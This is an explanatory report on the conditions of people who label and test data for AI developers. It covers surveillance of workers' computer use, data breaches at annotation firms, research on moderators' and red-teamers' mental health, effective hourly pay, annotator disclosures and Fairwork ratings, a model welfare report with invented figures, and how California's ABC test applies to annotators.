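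The best-known example is Meta's recording of its employees' computer use, which the company later suspended. Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) reported that the software would log keystrokes and mouse movements and take some screenshots. According to The Next Web (2026), it covered roughly 200 applications and was meant to help Meta's Muse Spark models carry out multi-step office tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* quotes the reason given in a memo to staff, that agents "struggle to replicate how humans interact with computers."

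RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* notes that employees worried the software would pick up passwords, health information and immigration status. Meta could have collected the same kind of data with far less private material by paying annotators to do sample tasks on test accounts with invented files, though such tasks may leave out the interruptions and odd habits of real office work.

RTÉ says that OpenAI reportedly asked contractors, through the company Handshake AI, to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. A contractor can agree to share her own writing, but she usually can't give permission on behalf of her employer or a customer named in the files.

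Outlier's tasks can include recordings too. Under the 2025 policy, the material people submit may contain characteristics of their voice, face and eyes, sometimes under a separate agreement. Unlike data from an identity check, these recordings are part of what the customer buys.

Scale AI told Reuters that it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. The policy is less restrictive and lets Scale AI use registration details, activity records and automatically collected data to "develop, research, and test improvements to our and our Customers' products and services." That could cover a good deal of AI development. A clause excluding monitoring records from model training would make the company's public assurance a commitment that annotators could hold it to.

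### Exposed records

Recordings and identity documents also create a security risk that annotators can do little about. In June 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI had left internal Google Docs open to anyone with the link. Some listed thousands of contractors' private email addresses. Others recorded individuals' earnings, described pay disputes or named people the company suspected of cheating, who might not have known they were on a publicly accessible list. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems. *Business Insider* found no sign that criminals had used the files.

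Mercor had a more serious incident in 2026. At the end of March, it confirmed a security breach connected to LiteLLM, open-source software that links applications to language models. Attackers had planted malicious code in the software, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including video interviews with applicants. Contractors soon sued, and one lawsuit alleged that the breach affected more than 40,000 people.

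Some annotators also lost work because of the breach. *Wired* reported in April that Meta had paused its projects with Mercor while it investigated, and that contractors on those projects could no longer log hours.

Storing data for less time limits the damage from such incidents. If Outlier deletes its ordinary screenshots on schedule, an attacker could copy only about a week's worth. But stolen face measurements could include those of people who stopped working there almost two years earlier, and they cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

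## What does the work do to annotators' health and income?

People who review violent or abusive material often report symptoms of depression and trauma, though studies so far can't establish how much of this the job causes. Researchers know far less about the health of people who rank ordinary chatbot answers or write expert tasks. The evidence on pay is clearer. Unpaid waiting, training and rejected tasks can leave annotators earning at least a quarter less per hour than advertised.

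### Clinical assessments

Most of the health evidence is about content moderators, who decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a website's rules. Their decisions often train automatic filters, so the job overlaps with annotation. But a moderator may see hundreds of disturbing images in a day, while someone comparing chatbot answers about tax law may see none.

The most reliable studies have a trained clinician interview each person. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues did this with 19 moderators and 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support. All lived around Seattle and had answered recruitment emails, social-media posts or flyers. The two groups were similar in age, education and income, but the moderators spent almost five hours a day on potentially distressing material.

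One of the 19 moderators had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and nobody in the comparison group did. Five of the 19 had scored above the usual cut-off for PTSD on a questionnaire. Questionnaires count symptoms such as poor sleep, which can have many causes, while an interviewer can ask what caused them. With only 19 people, one case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 26 percent.

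Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the others. If both groups faced the same risk, all three cases would fall among the moderators by chance about 7 percent of the time. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly. Past depression was also more common among the moderators (11 of 19, against 7 of 26). Gauthier's team did not assess anyone before they started the job, so some moderators may already have been depressed.

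The largest set of clinical diagnoses comes from a lawsuit in Kenya against Meta and the outsourcing firm Sama. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports in court on December 4, 2024. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with PTSD and other conditions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes his opinion that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

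These diagnoses are strong evidence that many of the people he examined were seriously ill. They can't show what share of moderators become ill, because he had no comparison group and the people he examined were among 185 who were suing over their treatment. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital, but a single case is even weaker evidence of how common such illness is.

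### Surveys of moderators

Surveys reach more people, and the better ones use validated scales, questionnaires that researchers have checked against other measures of the same condition. Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators, recruited through emails to contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26 percent scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48 percent above the cut-off for depression. The interviews in Seattle suggest that the PTSD figure overestimates actual illness.

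People who feel harmed by a job may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying one company, where 160 of about 200 moderators responded. Among them, 24 percent had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35 percent in an earlier anonymous online survey. Self-selection may explain part of the difference, but the company's moderators were also younger and mostly in Asia, while the earlier group was largely European.

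Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But Gauthier's team found that hours of exposure per day did not predict symptoms. The two results may be compatible, since most people in Gauthier's samples spent four hours or less a day on such material, which left little variation to study.

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

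### What is known about annotators

Studies of people who train or test chatbots are smaller and mostly use simpler questions. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a team at DeepMind asked people labeling toxic text whether the task harmed their wellbeing more than similar work without toxic language. For 30 percent, the most negative answer they gave was "much more", and for 32 percent it was "a bit more."

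DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes two pilots in which 120 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules. Seven said the task affected them about as much as similar work without harmful language, and seven said it affected them less. The other 106 thought they had seen no harmful language, so the pilots provide little evidence of how it affects people who do see it.

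Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful answers from a model to find its weaknesses. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans through two online communities. All had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are commonly stereotyped as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that stereotype.

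Their distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations, a large effect, and they felt that others saw their group less favorably than before. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants whose reactions were worrying. But individual self-esteem did not change significantly, many participants felt they were protecting people like themselves, and 14 wanted more time. The study had no group doing an equally demanding but harmless task, so some of the distress may have come from the effort. It may also understate the risk to others, because the team had excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma.

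Surveys in Africa often combine moderators and annotators. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports answers from 134 Kenyan data workers, recruited in December 2025 through a workers' collective. Sixty said they saw graphic content every day. Of the 134, 120 labeled data and 67 moderated content, so many did both, and the survey can't show which job exposed them to graphic content.

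Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which has about 800 members, told Rojas about labeling crime-scene photographs to train an AI model to write autopsy reports. He said annotators had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them and received no mental-health support. His account shows that image annotation can be as gruesome as content moderation, but not how common such projects are.

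The closest clinical evidence on ordinary ranking and expert writing comes from Gauthier's comparison group. None of its 26 members had PTSD or a current mood disorder at the first interview, though 31 percent scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression. The group included customer-support workers, who often deal with angry callers, so even these figures are a poor estimate for people who compare chatbot answers.

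### How the harm arises

Repeated exposure to disturbing material can leave people with images they can't get rid of. The international moderators in Gauthier's study reported an average of 13 unwanted work-related memories in two weeks. Those who found the worst of these memories more distressing tended to have more severe symptoms. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has recognized since 2013 that repeatedly viewing details of traumatic events for work can lead to PTSD.

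**Writing harmful prompts** adds a different kind of strain. A red-teamer testing whether a model will produce racist propaganda may have to write as a racist would. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this can cause moral injury, the guilt or shame of taking part in something that violates one's values. They cite an experiment in which people showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual character, although they knew the character wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when the character communicated only by text, as most chatbots do.

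Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews in which red-teamers described nightmares and intrusive thoughts, whereas red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that there has been little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

Quotas make it harder to pause. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They reached workers through social media and worker networks, and people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. Sixty-nine percent of those surveyed had target times for tasks, and more than half of that group said the targets were often too short for accurate work.

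A former Outlier worker described a red-teaming project that gave people two hours to make a model fail and paid nothing if they didn't succeed. Someone who becomes upset after 90 minutes on such a task has a strong financial reason to continue.

**Isolation and secrecy** can keep people from getting help. In Gauthier's international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more severe symptoms, though this may be partly because depressed people talk less. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on documenting crowdsourced data, notes that non-disclosure agreements often stop workers from discussing what they have seen, even to get support. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, also found that confidentiality rules silenced workers. They worked with the African Content Moderators Union to design their questionnaire for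 81 data workers.

Moderators also need to trust that a counselor won't tell their employer what they say. Spence and DeMarco found that people who worried about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service had more distress and more symptoms of trauma.

### Do protective measures work?

In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), partially blurring a disturbing image reduced negative feelings by about 26 percent on average, and 96 percent of participants could still interpret the image. A filter that made photographs look like paintings reduced distress by 45 percent, but it also made some images unsettling in a new way. These figures describe people's feelings while they looked at the pictures, so they don't show whether filters prevent illness.

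*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which greyscale and blurring improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate. An annotator can't outline a wound in a blurred photograph, but she could blur only the victim's face.

Park's team tested a similar approach with text. Eighty people moderated hateful comments, and some saw versions that hid the group under attack or replaced insults with milder words. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the changes did not significantly improve mood or reduce fatigue. With 80 people divided among four conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Participants also rated the softened comments as less hateful, which would distort data meant to measure how offensive the originals were.

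Showing workers pleasant images during breaks has had mixed results. Park and colleagues cite a study in which videos of landscapes and baby animals reduced negative emotions among people labeling car accidents. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested cute and awe-inspiring images on people moderating offensive text and found no benefit, and moderators with at least two years' experience reported more stress.

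Limiting exposure to sensitive content may protect annotators, but no good trial has tested this. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that less frequent exposure is safer, but their study compared different people at one point in time and didn't change anyone's schedule. In the US survey, only 1 percent of respondents had a cap on time spent with sensitive content. Rotating annotators between tasks also lacks a good trial. DeepMind's team suspected in 2022 that mixing harmful and harmless tasks and letting people skip some had protected its annotators, but had not tested this.

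An opt-out helps only if workers know what they will be shown and can afford to refuse it. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes sessions in which 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives worked on better warnings. The sessions produced design ideas, not evidence that warnings reduce harm. Most respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey could decline sensitive content or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign a consent form. One TELUS Digital worker, who described videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, said that opting out might leave no tasks.

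Some evidence suggests that counseling helps. People who used the wellbeing service at Spence and DeMarco's company had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Their general distress, however, was not significantly lower. Sixty-one percent of respondents said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 percent thought it had improved their mental health. In the US survey, 62 percent said their employer offered no mental-health support.

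The longest study of a support program is the outsourcing firm TaskUs's evaluation of its own program. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) collected surveys over 18 months from 311 moderators who could attend resilience training during paid hours. On a scale from 10 to 50, average secondary trauma was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year, while burnout increased slightly.

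This is encouraging but doesn't show that the training worked. The study had no comparison group, TaskUs screens applicants for psychological risk, and only 131 people completed the third survey. Some of the others had joined too late to take it, but anyone who quit because of the work would also be missing from it.

### What annotators earn

The median respondent to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30 percent were paid when no tasks were available. More than half were not paid for taking qualification tests, and 26 percent were not paid for training.

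Suppose an annotator at that median rate spends 29 hours a week on tasks, five waiting, and three on training and tests. The platform rejects work that took her two of the 29 hours, and pays nothing for it. Her effective hourly pay is

$15 × (29 − 2) / (29 + 5 + 3) = $405 / 37 ≈ $10.95

That is 27 percent below the advertised rate. It is above the federal minimum wage of $7.25 but below Missouri's minimum of $13.75 at the time of the survey. Her hours include time spent waiting for tasks, when 85 percent of respondents said their employer expected them to be on call. A platform might object to counting this time because she can do chores while she waits. Without it, she would earn $12.66 an hour.

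Unpaid work lowers annotators' effective hourly pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, describes John, a British student who did 36 hours of paid work for Outlier at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, for an effective wage of $11.25 an hour. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study in which workers in poorer countries were unpaid for about 34 percent of their time on a platform. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites research in which counting unpaid work lowered the median wage on Amazon Mechanical Turk from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour.

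Annotators can also lose income suddenly. Thirty-one percent of the US respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. In Kenya, members of the Data Labelers Association say that Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Its parent company, Scale AI, told Rojas that it had closed accounts that broke its rules and had paid for all completed tasks.

Pay in Africa is much lower. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred people who worked through online platforms. These workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than Egypt's average hourly wage of $1.01, but worked only about 12 hours a week. Their average of $59 a month was well under half the minimum wage, yet three-quarters depended on it to pay their bills. One worker had to wait 39 days for an intermediary to release each payment.

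The Kenyans surveyed in December 2025 worked longer hours, with about half working 40 to 60 hours a week. Their most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Someone earning $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour. Respondents who saw more graphic content did not earn more.

Evidence from Asia is less systematic. Most moderators in Gauthier's international survey were South Asian, and 79 percent of moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, but that band is too wide to show much. An Indian annotator told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended his account for breaking its rules and never paid him the $20 to $30 he had earned. An Indonesian annotator for another company liked the work but had no project that month.

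Outlier advertises far higher rates for experts, $30 to $50 an hour, but their income can be just as unpredictable. A US teacher with a doctorate told AlgorithmWatch that she had spent two hours reworking a document for Outlier and stood to be paid nothing because she couldn't fix the last error before the timer ran out. Another worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that experts recruited for their knowledge of biology ended up doing the same tasks as everyone else.

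### What workers value and how companies respond

Many annotators want to keep these jobs if the pay and conditions improve. In the US survey, 34 percent of respondents reported a disability, and several interviewees said that working from home let them earn money despite illness or caring for relatives. A GlobalLogic contractor had moved to online work because her long-term symptoms got worse each time she caught COVID at her previous job. Egyptian workers also valued working from home. In an interview with AlgorithmWatch, a researcher quoted one woman as saying that, despite all the difficulties, "I know that I'm free."

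Flexibility helps workers less when tasks are scarce. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, described leaving her computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. when a well-paid job appeared. Remote work also doesn't guarantee that employers will accommodate disabilities. Only three of the 42 people with disabilities who answered a question about accommodations had received one.

Companies dispute much of the criticism. Scale AI told Rojas that it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. It also said its hourly rates match or exceed the local minimum wage. OpenAI said it has strict rules on safety and fair pay for its subcontractors, and acts when a subcontractor breaks them.

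Anthropic said it requires its subcontractors to protect the wellbeing of people who handle sensitive content and to pay data labelers at least $16 an hour. If that minimum applied only to time spent on accepted work, the annotator in the calculation above would earn about $11.70 for each hour she worked.

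## What do developers report about their annotators, and what should a report contain?

Developers and researchers often describe the rules that protect their annotators but publish few figures on what annotators earn or experience. For example, a reader may learn that counseling was available, but not how many people used it. Platforms already have most of the records needed for a better report.

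### Datasheets and checklists

Researchers can document a dataset in a datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It includes questions about who collected the data, how much crowdworkers earned, whether an ethics board reviewed the project, and whether people could withdraw their consent. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in the same year. These describe annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and training, mainly so that users can judge whose views the labels represent.

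Conferences have turned similar questions into checklists for authors. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language technology, uses one that covers instructions to annotators, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review and demographics. Authors also have to discuss whether the pay was adequate for where the annotators live. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS expects authors to pay data workers at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector." It is unclear from that wording whether a US laboratory owes its Kenyan annotators the American minimum or the Kenyan one. Authors can answer "no" to a checklist question and explain why.

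Before these checklists became common, only 2 percent of the crowdwork papers that Shmueli and his coauthors counted mentioned ethics review. Model developers also disclosed little about labor. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, scored ten developers on seven questions about data labor, including wages, locations and protections, and the average was 17 percent. The average across all 100 questions, most of them unrelated to labor, reached 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, though the questions and companies had changed.

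### Two statements from 2026

Counts like these show whether a team disclosed something, but not whether the disclosure was useful. *PRISM*, a study of language models' internal activity, used a related laboratory's staff as annotators without separate ethics review. It has an appendix section on recruitment, consent and ethics. The researchers justify the lack of review by noting that annotators gave no sensitive information about themselves and that the prompts were public or invented.

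This disclosure is candid, and the work (checking lists of instructions for errors) was probably harmless. But the section covers only what annotators were told about the use of their labels, not whether they could refuse. Refusing can be harder for staff than for crowdworkers, because staff supervisors may remember it. The phrase "regular compensated research time" shows that the annotators were paid, but not how much or for how many hours.

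The researchers state that the released data doesn't identify individual annotators, but their acknowledgments thank two people by name for the annotation. Since two annotators did the calibration work, readers can guess whose disagreements the published figures describe. The two may well have wanted the credit, but a project this small can't offer both credit and anonymity, so the team should ask annotators which they prefer.

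Parrish and colleagues give a fuller account for Pluralis, their test of chatbots in six places in Asia, because they describe the groups of annotators separately. Two vendors, Welo Data and DesiCrew, supplied the paid annotators. Welo Data gives sensitive content only to people who opt in, lets them leave without consequences and runs a confidential 24-hour assistance program. DesiCrew assesses applicants' resilience, limits screen time, rotates tasks and provides in-house counselors.

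The volunteers had less support than the paid workers. Three volunteers in Bangladesh rated material about self-harm, sex and violence. They received warnings, could take breaks and could contact the research lead. Volunteers in Taiwan could withdraw at any time, but their team added no psychological support. Describing all the annotators as one group would have hidden this difference between paid and unpaid workers.

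Neither the wellbeing section nor the ethics appendix gives figures for pay, hours, withdrawals, use of counseling or DesiCrew's "strict" screen-time limits. Readers can roughly estimate the workload in Pakistan, where three volunteers, one of them an author of the paper, had about a week. The Pakistani training set contains 246 prompts in English and Urdu, and three models answered each prompt. If each volunteer rated all 738 answers at two minutes apiece, each did about 25 hours of unpaid work.

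### Company commitments

Developers usually publish a system card or technical report with a new model, describing its abilities and risks, and some of these documents mention annotators. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described a right to opt out of unpleasant tasks, a "market wage," mandatory breaks and wellness surveys, but gave neither the wage nor the survey results. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic said that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe practices, and referred to wellness standards in its contracts. Google said in its technical report on the first Gemini models that its contracts require vendors to pay at least a local living wage.

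Google based that policy on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. In 2021 it published a paper on "data enrichment," its term for labeling and similar work, to help companies take workers' wellbeing into account. Its guidance has five main parts:

- Choose a suitable way of paying people, and pay them above the local living wage.
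- Run a pilot before the main project.
- Select workers who suit the task.
- Test the instructions before giving them to workers.
- Set up regular ways for workers to communicate with the project team.

Developers can use a pilot to check whether the rate per task delivers the promised hourly wage. If a task takes twice as long as they expected, the rate has to double.

DeepMind adopted the guidance and published a case study with the Partnership in 2022. Together with Google's contract clause, this is good evidence that the guidance changed one company's procedures. It is weaker evidence about wages, because a clause in a vendor's contract doesn't show what the vendor paid its workers. GlobalLogic's Gemini workers have complained about their pay, but the complaints don't establish that the clause was breached. GlobalLogic's pay records, including records of unpaid time, could settle that.

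Supplier codes have a similar weakness. Amazon told Silva that its supply-chain standards require all suppliers to provide safe conditions and respectful treatment. But its promotional material for the data-labeling vendors on its cloud marketplace describes checks on cybersecurity, technology controls and non-disclosure agreements, and does not indicate that Amazon checks working conditions.

Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) describes a more developed system. The company has more than 16,000 direct suppliers in 108 countries. Its supplier code requires fair pay and healthy conditions, and suppliers must pass Microsoft's human-rights requirements on to their subcontractors. Suppliers' workers can report problems anonymously through Microsoft's hotline. The company also commissioned a human rights assessment of generative AI. According to Silva, the assessment identified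 low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers.

Microsoft has gone further in the factories that make its devices. An outside firm ran an anonymous survey on workers' phones at 40 suppliers, and 18,305 of 54,938 workers answered. The selected suppliers then completed 555 improvements. An outside organization also follows up with people who complained through a separate factory hotline, asking whether they are satisfied and whether anyone has retaliated. The third of workers who answered the survey may not be typical of the rest, but the program shows that a large buyer can reach workers it doesn't employ. Annotators should be easier to survey than factory workers, since they already work online.

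### Fairwork's ratings

Outside assessors can check companies' promises against other evidence. Fairwork (2025), the academic project that rates platforms, scored 16 online-work platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each category is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only if it has the first. For pay, the first point requires paying on time for all completed work, and the second requires paying at least the local minimum wage.

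Fairwork's researchers read contracts and policies, asked managers for evidence, and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, without aiming for a representative sample. The Oxford Internet Institute, one of Fairwork's two host institutions, describes a score of 10 out of 10 as complying with "the bare minimum."

| Platform | Score in 2025 | Points earned for |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 8 | Everything except equity in management and collective bargaining |
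| Prolific | 5 | Paying for completed work, managing the supply of work, health and safety, clear terms, fair contracts |
| Appen | 3 | Managing the supply of work, health and safety, access to representation |
| Remotasks (Scale AI) | 2 | Managing the supply of work, health and safety |
| Clickworker | 1 | Paying for completed work |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | – |

These ratings are useful only to people who know which platform did the work. NVIDIA's team named Translated and Scale AI as its suppliers, so readers can find the scores of 8 for Translated and 2 for Scale AI's Remotasks, although Scale AI may have used a different platform. Community Alignment mentions only "a data labeling platform," which is too vague for readers to look up a score.

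A missing point means that Fairwork found too little evidence, which isn't proof of bad conditions. Platforms can also gain points by changing their policies. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service. Better terms give workers something to appeal to, but pay records would be stronger evidence that their lives had improved. Fairwork (2025) also examined a specialist AI supplier, Humans in the Loop, in a separate case study called *Who Powers AI?*

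The minimum-wage point is the most exact part of the method. If M is the local hourly minimum and A is the average number of tasks people finish in an hour, the fair rate per task is

F = M / (0.83 × A)

The 0.83 in the formula allows for inexperienced workers, who are slower. With a minimum wage of $15 and an average of six tasks an hour, the platform would have to pay about $3.00 a task instead of $2.50. It must show that at least 85 percent of its workers earn more than the fair rate on each type of task. But the formula leaves out time spent waiting or taking unpaid tests, so a platform could pass even if some annotators earn less than the minimum wage when their whole working day is counted.

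Scale AI called the evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said the score did not fully reflect its improvements, including help with deactivated accounts and base payments to reduce unpaid time. Its complaint about the scoring has some merit, because a platform must meet every condition to earn a point, so one that meets three of the four conditions on appeals gets nothing for them. But the conditions are public, and the pay test is mostly arithmetic. Scale AI could support its claim to pay at least local minimum wages by publishing what people on Remotasks earned.

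Appen told Silva it had since introduced rates equivalent to at least the local minimum wage for all contributors, and that people on sensitive or high-risk projects could use wellness services on demand. Fairwork had already credited Appen with reducing unpaid tests, one of 56 changes the rated platforms made after the previous report in July 2023. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, but several platforms said Fairwork had influenced them.

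### A model annotator welfare report

An annotator welfare report is a published account of annotators' pay, exposure to harmful material, support, consent and ways to complain. The platform and the developer need to write it together, because the platform has the pay records, while the developer chooses the material and often sets the deadline. Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, lists overtime pressure from buyers' timelines among the risks to these workers. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* warns that one company's decisions can affect people throughout the chain, and that data vendors get less attention than the leading AI labs.

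Suppose the Dublin platform hires 240 people for three months to test whether the Californian developer's chatbot gives dangerous answers about violence and self-harm. They live in a country with a minimum wage equivalent to $12 an hour, and the advertised rate is $18. All the figures in this report are invented:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Hours | 24,000 paid; 6,000 unpaid (2,900 waiting, 1,900 in training and tests, 1,200 on rejected work) |
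| Effective hourly pay | Median $14.60; lowest-paid tenth $10.90 or less; 31 people below the minimum wage |
| Exposure | 90 people saw graphic material, for a median of 1.4 hours per working day; 11 people exceeded the two-hour limit |
| Support | 34 of the 90 used counseling; in an anonymous survey, 12 others had wanted it but not asked |
| Refusals | 37 people declined graphic material; they then averaged 24 paid hours a month, against 35 for everyone else |
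| Complaints | 64 (41 about pay, 15 about suspensions, 8 other); 38 upheld, 17 rejected, 9 still open; $5,300 repaid |
| Consent | 171 people agreed to publication of their ratings; 69 refused |
| Data kept | Screenshots for 7 days, face measurements until the identity check is complete, ratings for 5 years, payment records for 6 years |

With the unpaid hours counted, average pay in this example is

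$18 × 24,000 / 30,000 = $14.40

An average alone would not show that 31 people earned less than the minimum wage. The report gives the pay level below which the lowest-paid tenth fell, because the lowest individual figure might reflect one person's computer trouble and would reveal her pay to anyone who knew about the trouble.

The most uncomfortable finding for the platform is probably that people who declined graphic material got almost a third less work. The platform should have to explain this gap, though it doesn't prove retaliation, since the graphic tasks may have lasted longer. Readers would not have learned of the gap if the platform had reported only a promise that anyone could opt out "without consequence".

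### Can a company be trusted to report on itself?

A company can turn a welfare report into advertising by reporting only on its best project, or by counting only the hours it paid for. The platform and developer should therefore agree on definitions before work starts and list every project they leave out. An outside assessor should check a sample of pay records and contact annotators without going through their managers. Fairwork recruited most of its survey participants directly. When one platform's management helped send invitations, Fairwork surveyed more people than it needed so the platform could not know whose answers counted.

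Buyers who favor vendors with few complaints or little use of counseling give vendors a reason to discourage both. A platform with 240 annotators and no complaints about pay is more likely to have a bad complaints system than a payroll without errors. Companies with good results are also more likely to report voluntarily, a bias that mandatory supply-chain disclosure could reduce.

Detailed reports can expose individuals on small teams. Nine of the Pluralis paper's coauthors rated the Korean-language answers, and the paper describes them as five men and four women, eight of them graduate students and one a researcher. Readers who know the Korean team could easily work out who the researcher is. That is harmless here, but it wouldn't be if the paper had also reported that the researcher sought counseling. The three volunteers in Bangladesh would be at least as easy to identify.

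A small team can instead publish the conditions that applied to everyone, such as the pay rate, expected hours, type of material and right to leave. It can send figures on outcomes such as complaints and use of counseling to an outside body, which combines them with figures from other projects before publishing anything.

Larger projects can withhold figures for groups of fewer than ten people, but they have to check that readers can't work out those figures by subtraction. Suppose the Dublin platform reports that 34 people used counseling, 33 of them in the capital, and withholds the figure for a small town where six annotators live. Readers can subtract 33 from 34 and learn that one of the six used it. The platform would have to withhold the figure for the capital too.

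## Who is the employer, and what have courts decided?

By law, an employer has to keep payroll records, pay at least the minimum wage and insure its workers against injury. Most crowdwork platforms avoid these duties by treating annotators as independent contractors. This is misclassification if the annotators legally count as employees. Workers have accused Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor of it, but the largest case, against Scale AI, led to a settlement that doesn't decide whether the workers were employees. In Kenya, courts have ruled that former moderators can sue Meta even though a contractor hired them.

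### What depends on employee status

California employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents annotators suing Scale AI and Surge AI, notes in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that independent contractors have none of these protections. Employees also have workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after an injury at work, regardless of fault. Federal law protects employees who form a union, but it excludes contractors, who may face antitrust claims if they jointly demand higher pay.

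Suppose a Californian annotator does 30 hours of tasks in a week at $20 an hour, plus 10 hours of unpaid training. She earns $600 for 40 hours, or $15 an hour. If she is a contractor, no minimum wage applies. If she is an employee, she still has no federal minimum-wage claim, because federal law averages pay over the week and $15 is above $7.25. But California requires at least its own minimum, $16.90 in 2026, for each hour separately. The platform would therefore owe her at least

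10 × $16.90 = $169

for that week's training.

Many annotators value choosing their own hours, and platforms say contractor status makes this possible. No law requires employees to work fixed shifts, but stricter rules on who counts as a contractor can cause people to lose work. When California tightened its test in 2019, Vox Media ended its contracts with about 200 freelancers in the state.

### California's ABC test

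California presumes that a worker is an employee. To overcome that presumption, a company has to prove all three parts of the ABC test:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B.** The work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker has an established business of her own, of the same kind as the work.

Suppose an annotator in Fresno logs on whenever she likes. Software assigns her tasks, stops paying her when a timer runs out, and scores her answers. People with low scores get less work.

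| Part | The platform's best argument | The annotator's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| A | She chooses her hours, can refuse projects and can work for competitors. The instructions only describe what the client wants. | Once she logs on, software decides what she does, how long she can take and whether she gets more work. |
| B | The platform is a technology company that connects clients with freelancers. | The platform sells labeled data, and she produces it. |
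| C | She works for several platforms and takes other freelance jobs. | She has no clients of her own, doesn't advertise and can't set her price. |

Judges could reasonably disagree about part A, since she does choose her own hours. Part B is much harder for the platform to satisfy. Uber and Lyft also argued that they were technology companies, and California courts rejected that argument at a preliminary stage in 2020. Voters then exempted app-based drivers from the test, but not annotators. A company that only introduces experts to developers, and leaves them to agree on the work and price, would have a better case. Mercor began as a recruiting business, but Katya's account of managers running a project for an unnamed client makes that description less convincing.

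Working for several platforms isn't enough to satisfy part C. In 2018 California's Supreme Court listed incorporation, licensing and advertising as typical signs that someone has chosen to go into business. A vet who rates a chatbot's advice to pet owners may have her own practice, but treating animals is arguably a different business from rating answers.

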